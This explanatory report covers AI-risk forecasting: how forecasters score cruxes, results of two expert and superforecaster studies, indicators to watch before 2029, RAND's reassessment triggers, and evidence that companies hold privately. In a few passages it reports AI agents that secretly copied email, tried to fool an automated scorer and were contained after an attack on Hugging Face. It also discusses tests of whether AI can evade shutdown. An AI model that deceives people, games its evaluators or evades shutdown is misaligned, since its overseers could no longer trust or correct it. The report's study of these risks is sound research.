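Forecasters can look for evidence of how dangerous AI is without waiting for a disaster. One way is to find a crux, a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. A crux is more useful if the answer will arrive within a few years and the person is unsure what it will be. Even an event that would alarm everybody makes a poor crux if people are already almost certain that it won't happen.

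### How to score a question

Value of information measures how much a person expects the answer to a question to change their forecast. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her forecast will rise to 28% if it does and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't.

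Alice can't simply average these changes, because they cancel out: 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% gives 20%, her present forecast. If she expected the evidence to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already. The score therefore uses the size of each change, whatever its direction:

value of information = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now),

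where D(p, q) = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as the change gets larger. For Alice, the rise scores 0.0184 and the fall scores 0.0061, so the value of information is 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061 = 0.0104. To interpret this number, researchers divide it by the most she could learn, which is the value of finding out for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. For a forecast of 20%, that maximum is 0.50, so the question would remove about 2% of Alice's uncertainty, similar to the scores of the best questions in the study.

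The score depends on Alice's beliefs. Someone who gives the same event a 1% chance may find the question almost useless, even if the event would alarm him just as much. The score also measures changes in belief, not in what anybody should do. One participant who thought the risk was low wrote that governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity will die exactly as they would to a 25% chance. In his view, a lot of evidence about AI could change people's estimates of the risk without changing what governments should do.

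### Seventy-five questions from interviews

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters, who put the risk of extinction at 0.25% on average, spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list.

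The superforecasters also scored ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting websites. Among the questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The table shows some of the scores for that period.

| Event | Source | Average share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people in a country from voting, travelling or using their money | Interviews | 3.55% |
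| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI, doubles every two years | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Experts judge that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction will become possible and cheap to make | Interviews | 1.37% |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively, according to the company or outside experts | Interviews | 0.98% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | Website | 0.28% |
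| An AI passes a particular version of the Turing test | Website | 0.27% |

The size of the advantage is uncertain because a few answers can change it substantially. One superforecaster gave the first event in the table a 0.5% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of extinction risk 100-fold, from 0.1% to 10%. Without that answer, the interview questions would be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones, instead of nine. The popular questions were also a weak baseline, since nobody had written them to be informative about extinction. The study is a good reason to choose questions deliberately, but weaker evidence that these questions are the right ones.

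Answers to conditional questions can also be unreliable. McCaslin and colleagues report that the forecasters often contradicted themselves at first. For example, someone might put the risk of extinction at 1%, the chance of an event at 50%, and the risk of extinction after that event at 5%. The last two figures imply a total risk of at least 2.5% (0.5 × 5%), which contradicts the 1%. The researchers checked for such errors and asked the forecasters to correct them.

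Eleven experts who were more worried about AI answered some of the same questions. They found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than those about 2030, with an average score of 5.9% compared with 0.63%. They therefore expected to learn relatively little by the end of the decade about the risk of extinction. Each expert answered only a few questions, but the difference did not depend on any one expert or question.

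### Twenty-two people who disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring people with opposing views closer together. In April and May 2023, they recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, debated and proposed cruxes that could be settled by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

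At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Much of this small change had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap well, because each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

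The study's definition of existential catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse that would keep the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than Bales's definition, which includes a permanent dictatorship. The table gives the median answers for several possible events.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
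|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate of the extinction risk reaches 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
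| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| American economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The medians in the same row may come from different people, so they may not be exactly consistent. Each group's most informative question was whether people whose judgement it trusted would change their minds. This may be a sensible question, since those people would presumably have a reason, but it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade them.

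The median participant in each group would not have changed their forecast if economic growth reached 4%, or if the American government required companies to test AI before release, though people often argue about both topics. Yet the groups disagreed about whether the government would require this testing by 2030, with median forecasts of 80% and 10%.

### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

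The question about METR reduced disagreement the most. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this by comparing every concerned participant with every sceptic, for a total of 121 pairs. In the median pair, Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

| | Yael | Blake | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR makes the finding | 31.5% | 15% | |
| Risk now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
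| Risk if METR makes the finding | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael and Blake, because she would become much more worried and he would hardly react. A negative finding would narrow it, but only because she would become slightly less worried. The researchers combined the pair's two probabilities of a positive finding into one, 22.2%. The expected gap is then 21.7 points (0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2), one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is about 5%, or 1.2 points.

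Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Some concerned people would worry less if there were one, because it would show that the tests had caught the danger early. One sceptic pointed out that AI might only barely meet the conditions, and that people would probably respond by improving their safeguards.

A single question can rarely be expected to settle most of a large disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that if one could, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The exception is when they disagree about how likely each answer is. Suppose Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance, so they would almost agree by the end of 2030, when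 they would know whether it had happened.

The real participants disagreed mainly about later decades. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Their median probabilities for a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. Events before 2030 can provide little evidence about whether a danger will arrive in 20 years or 400.

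### Which questions already have answers?

Most of the questions for 2030 are still open, and those with early answers are a biased sample. A question about whether an event will happen can be answered yes as soon as it does, but can't be answered no until the deadline passes. The early answers to questions about dangerous events will therefore all be alarming, and the reassuring ones will arrive at the end of 2030.

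The question about deceptive AI seems to have such an early answer. One of its conditions is that a leading developer publicly reports deceptive behaviour by one of its most advanced systems. OpenAI's disclosures in 2026, including one about an agent that wrote programs to secretly copy email, appear to meet it. A strict judge might object that many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. On average, the superforecasters had given this event a 32% chance and the concerned experts 66%.

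On average, the superforecasters expected such an event to multiply their estimate of the extinction risk by 3.2, while the experts expected it to multiply theirs by only 1.1. But a few large changes can raise an average like this. Across all the interview questions about 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ranged from no change to a 1.5-fold increase.

METR has not found that AI agents could evade shutdown in the real world. In early 2026, it judged that they could not make a rogue deployment highly robust. That could change with a later assessment.

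Another crux was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system worth at least $10 million after it sought power. OpenAI contained its agents after the attack on Hugging Face and later paused some training, but stopping agents may not count as disabling the model that runs them, so careful judges could disagree about whether the event has happened. The question about revenue is easier to judge, and so far the answer is on course to be yes. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, but for the answer to be yes, revenue for the whole field would have to keep doubling every two years until 2030.

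Seven of the superforecasters answered again in early 2024, before any of these events. Two had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and five had not changed theirs. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the two had reacted to news or to thinking through detailed scenarios. To find out whether the incidents of 2026 affected the forecasts, researchers would have to ask the same people again, as McCaslin and colleagues propose doing once the questions resolve.

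### Indicators to watch until 2029

Both studies scored questions by what their answers would reveal about extinction or collapse by 2100. Judging whether AI will cause a major harm event by 2029 requires indicators that change sooner and cover smaller disasters. The table compares six such indicators.

| Indicator | If effects stay ordinary | If graver outcomes are approaching | Late 2026 | What could mislead |
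|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long real-world projects completed by AI | Agents still need frequent help with projects lasting weeks | Agents finish such projects reliably with little supervision | Even odds of success on test tasks that take a person about a week | Test tasks have clearer goals than most work |
| AI-driven speed-up of AI research | A single gain, then a steady pace | The pace keeps rising, even after allowing for spending and chips | Roughly doubled at Anthropic, with a smaller rise at OpenAI | Hidden data, and companies catching up with rivals |
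| Uplift trials with current models | AI users complete laboratory work about as often as internet users | AI users succeed much more often, especially if they already have some skill | No clear benefit with mid-2025 models, and no known laboratory trial of 2026 models | Few successes, and participants who are all novices |
| Harm outside tests | Many frauds and small incidents that people contain | Damage grows and agents or attacks become harder to stop | Real break-ins and disrupted services, all far below a major harm event | More searching finds more incidents, and AI's role is often unproven |
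| Time to exploit flaws against time to repair them | Most organisations repair flaws before attackers use them | Hospitals and utilities stay exposed for longer | Some automated attacks take under three hours, but many repairs take far longer | Averages hide the slowest organisations |
| Productivity and employment | Gradual change, concentrated in some jobs | Misuse: no particular change. Very rapid AI progress: perhaps a late, sharp change | Fewer young workers in exposed jobs, but little change in the wider job market | Recessions, and delays in adoption |

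Economic data provide little evidence about the risk that a small group will misuse AI, but they are much more useful for testing forecasts of mass unemployment. A government planning both job training and disease prevention therefore can't rely on one overall measure of AI's importance.

The indicators of capability also overlap. A better model is likely to complete longer projects and to speed up research, so progress on both is partly the same evidence. Suppose each observation is three times as likely when graver outcomes are approaching as when they are not. Together, the two observations multiply the odds of those outcomes by nine if they are independent, but only by three if one repeats the other.

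Capability and harm also do not always increase together. If hospitals became more exposed to attacks while the best models barely improved, the cause might be cheaper attack tools or old software, and restricting new models would do little to reduce that exposure.

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams have said they are building metrics together. Ordinary test scores would not distinguish their views well, since both sides think AI may soon beat human experts on them. A more useful metric would test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI has to learn many skills from use in the world. Researchers could place a new model in an unfamiliar job and record how much experience it needs before it matches a trained employee. If each new generation of models needed far less experience, slow adoption would be less of an obstacle to further progress.

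### RAND's triggers for reassessment

Indicators are easier to act on if people decide beforehand which results would make them reconsider. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two such results, AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and the automation of more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios.

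GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of about a working week is close to the trigger for software projects, but a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach two weeks around the end of 2026 and four weeks in spring 2027. A company that needs nine successes in ten would have to wait longer. RAND's summary gives no success rate, so one reader could think the trigger had been met a year or more before another did. Planners who adopt the trigger should add a success rate and specify that the projects come from real work.

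The trigger for AI research is harder to measure. The share of short research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete doesn't show how much research AI has automated, because people still supply most of the main ideas. The pace of research gives some indirect evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which is about what automating half of the work would do, so the company could be near this trigger. But METR's plausible range is wide, and causes other than AI may explain part of the increase.

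RAND recommends basing safety measures on what AI can do and whether those capabilities help attackers more than defenders. Help for workers can be based on observed changes in jobs. This division makes sense because a government can retrain workers who have lost their jobs, but it can't undo deaths from an epidemic.

Assessments also have to be frequent enough for the trigger to be useful. If a time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reports (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). RAND proposes following several indicators continuously, because any single measure may fail. Language models drafted most of the RAND study under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it. Its two triggers are examples and were not chosen by testing which thresholds work best.

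### Private evidence and missing evidence

AI companies already have some of the evidence that outsiders want. Anthropic redacted most of the data that METR found most informative about the speed-up of Anthropic's research. AI companies also have records of how they trained the agents that misbehaved, which could help show whether training rewarded cheating, as Bengio suspects.

RAND expects companies to be reluctant to share figures on automated research, because rivals could benefit and regulators or the public might react badly. A company that publishes alone takes these risks, while everyone gains from the information. RAND therefore suggests that companies agree on standard measurements, either voluntarily or through a government-organised arrangement. Without standard measurements, outsiders have to infer the degree of automation from indirect signs, which is far less reliable.

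A company's silence can be evidence if outsiders know that it ran a test. If, hypothetically, the company would publish a reassuring result 90% of the time and an alarming one 50% of the time, silence would be five times as likely after an alarming result (50% against 10%). Someone who had thought the two results equally likely should then put the chance of an alarming one at 83%. A company that wants to advertise its model's power might instead prefer to publish the alarming result. But the lack of a reported problem is still weaker evidence of safety than independent tests that found no problem.

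Governments hold private evidence too. In 2024 the NCSC, which is part of an intelligence agency, reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks but gave no figure for it. Officials may have good reasons to keep the details secret, since they could reveal sources or help attackers. But they could still let independent experts with security clearance examine the evidence and publish a general judgement of its strength.

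Other evidence is in company records that nobody has examined. OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered some of their 2026 incidents long after they happened, so an honest report from either company in the meantime could have left out incidents that its own computers had recorded. Regular searches by outside investigators would help find such incidents, but a rule that only required companies to report known incidents would not.

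Other evidence is missing and would require new research. The most obvious example is a laboratory trial with 2026 models that includes people with some training in biology. We can roughly estimate the value of such a trial from how much its result would change forecasts. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if 25% of AI users but only 5% of internet users succeeded in a repeat of the 2025 trial. If they give that result a 10% chance, any other result should lower their estimate to about 0.14%, because 0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.14% is about 0.2%.

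By the formula above, the trial would remove about 3% of their uncertainty about an outbreak in 2028. The superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* gave only two of 23 questions a higher average score. The comparison is loose because those questions concern extinction by 2100 and the 10% is a made-up figure. But a new trial of similar length could produce an answer well before 2029.

Records of how long hospitals and utilities remain exposed to known software flaws would also help. Much of the raw information exists, but someone would have to combine it from software makers, security companies and thousands of organisations.

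The number of people who would attempt an attack is harder to estimate. Police and intelligence agencies may see some failed attempts, but people who never tried because they expected to fail leave no record. Estimates of misuse will therefore remain uncertain even if companies publish everything they know about their models.
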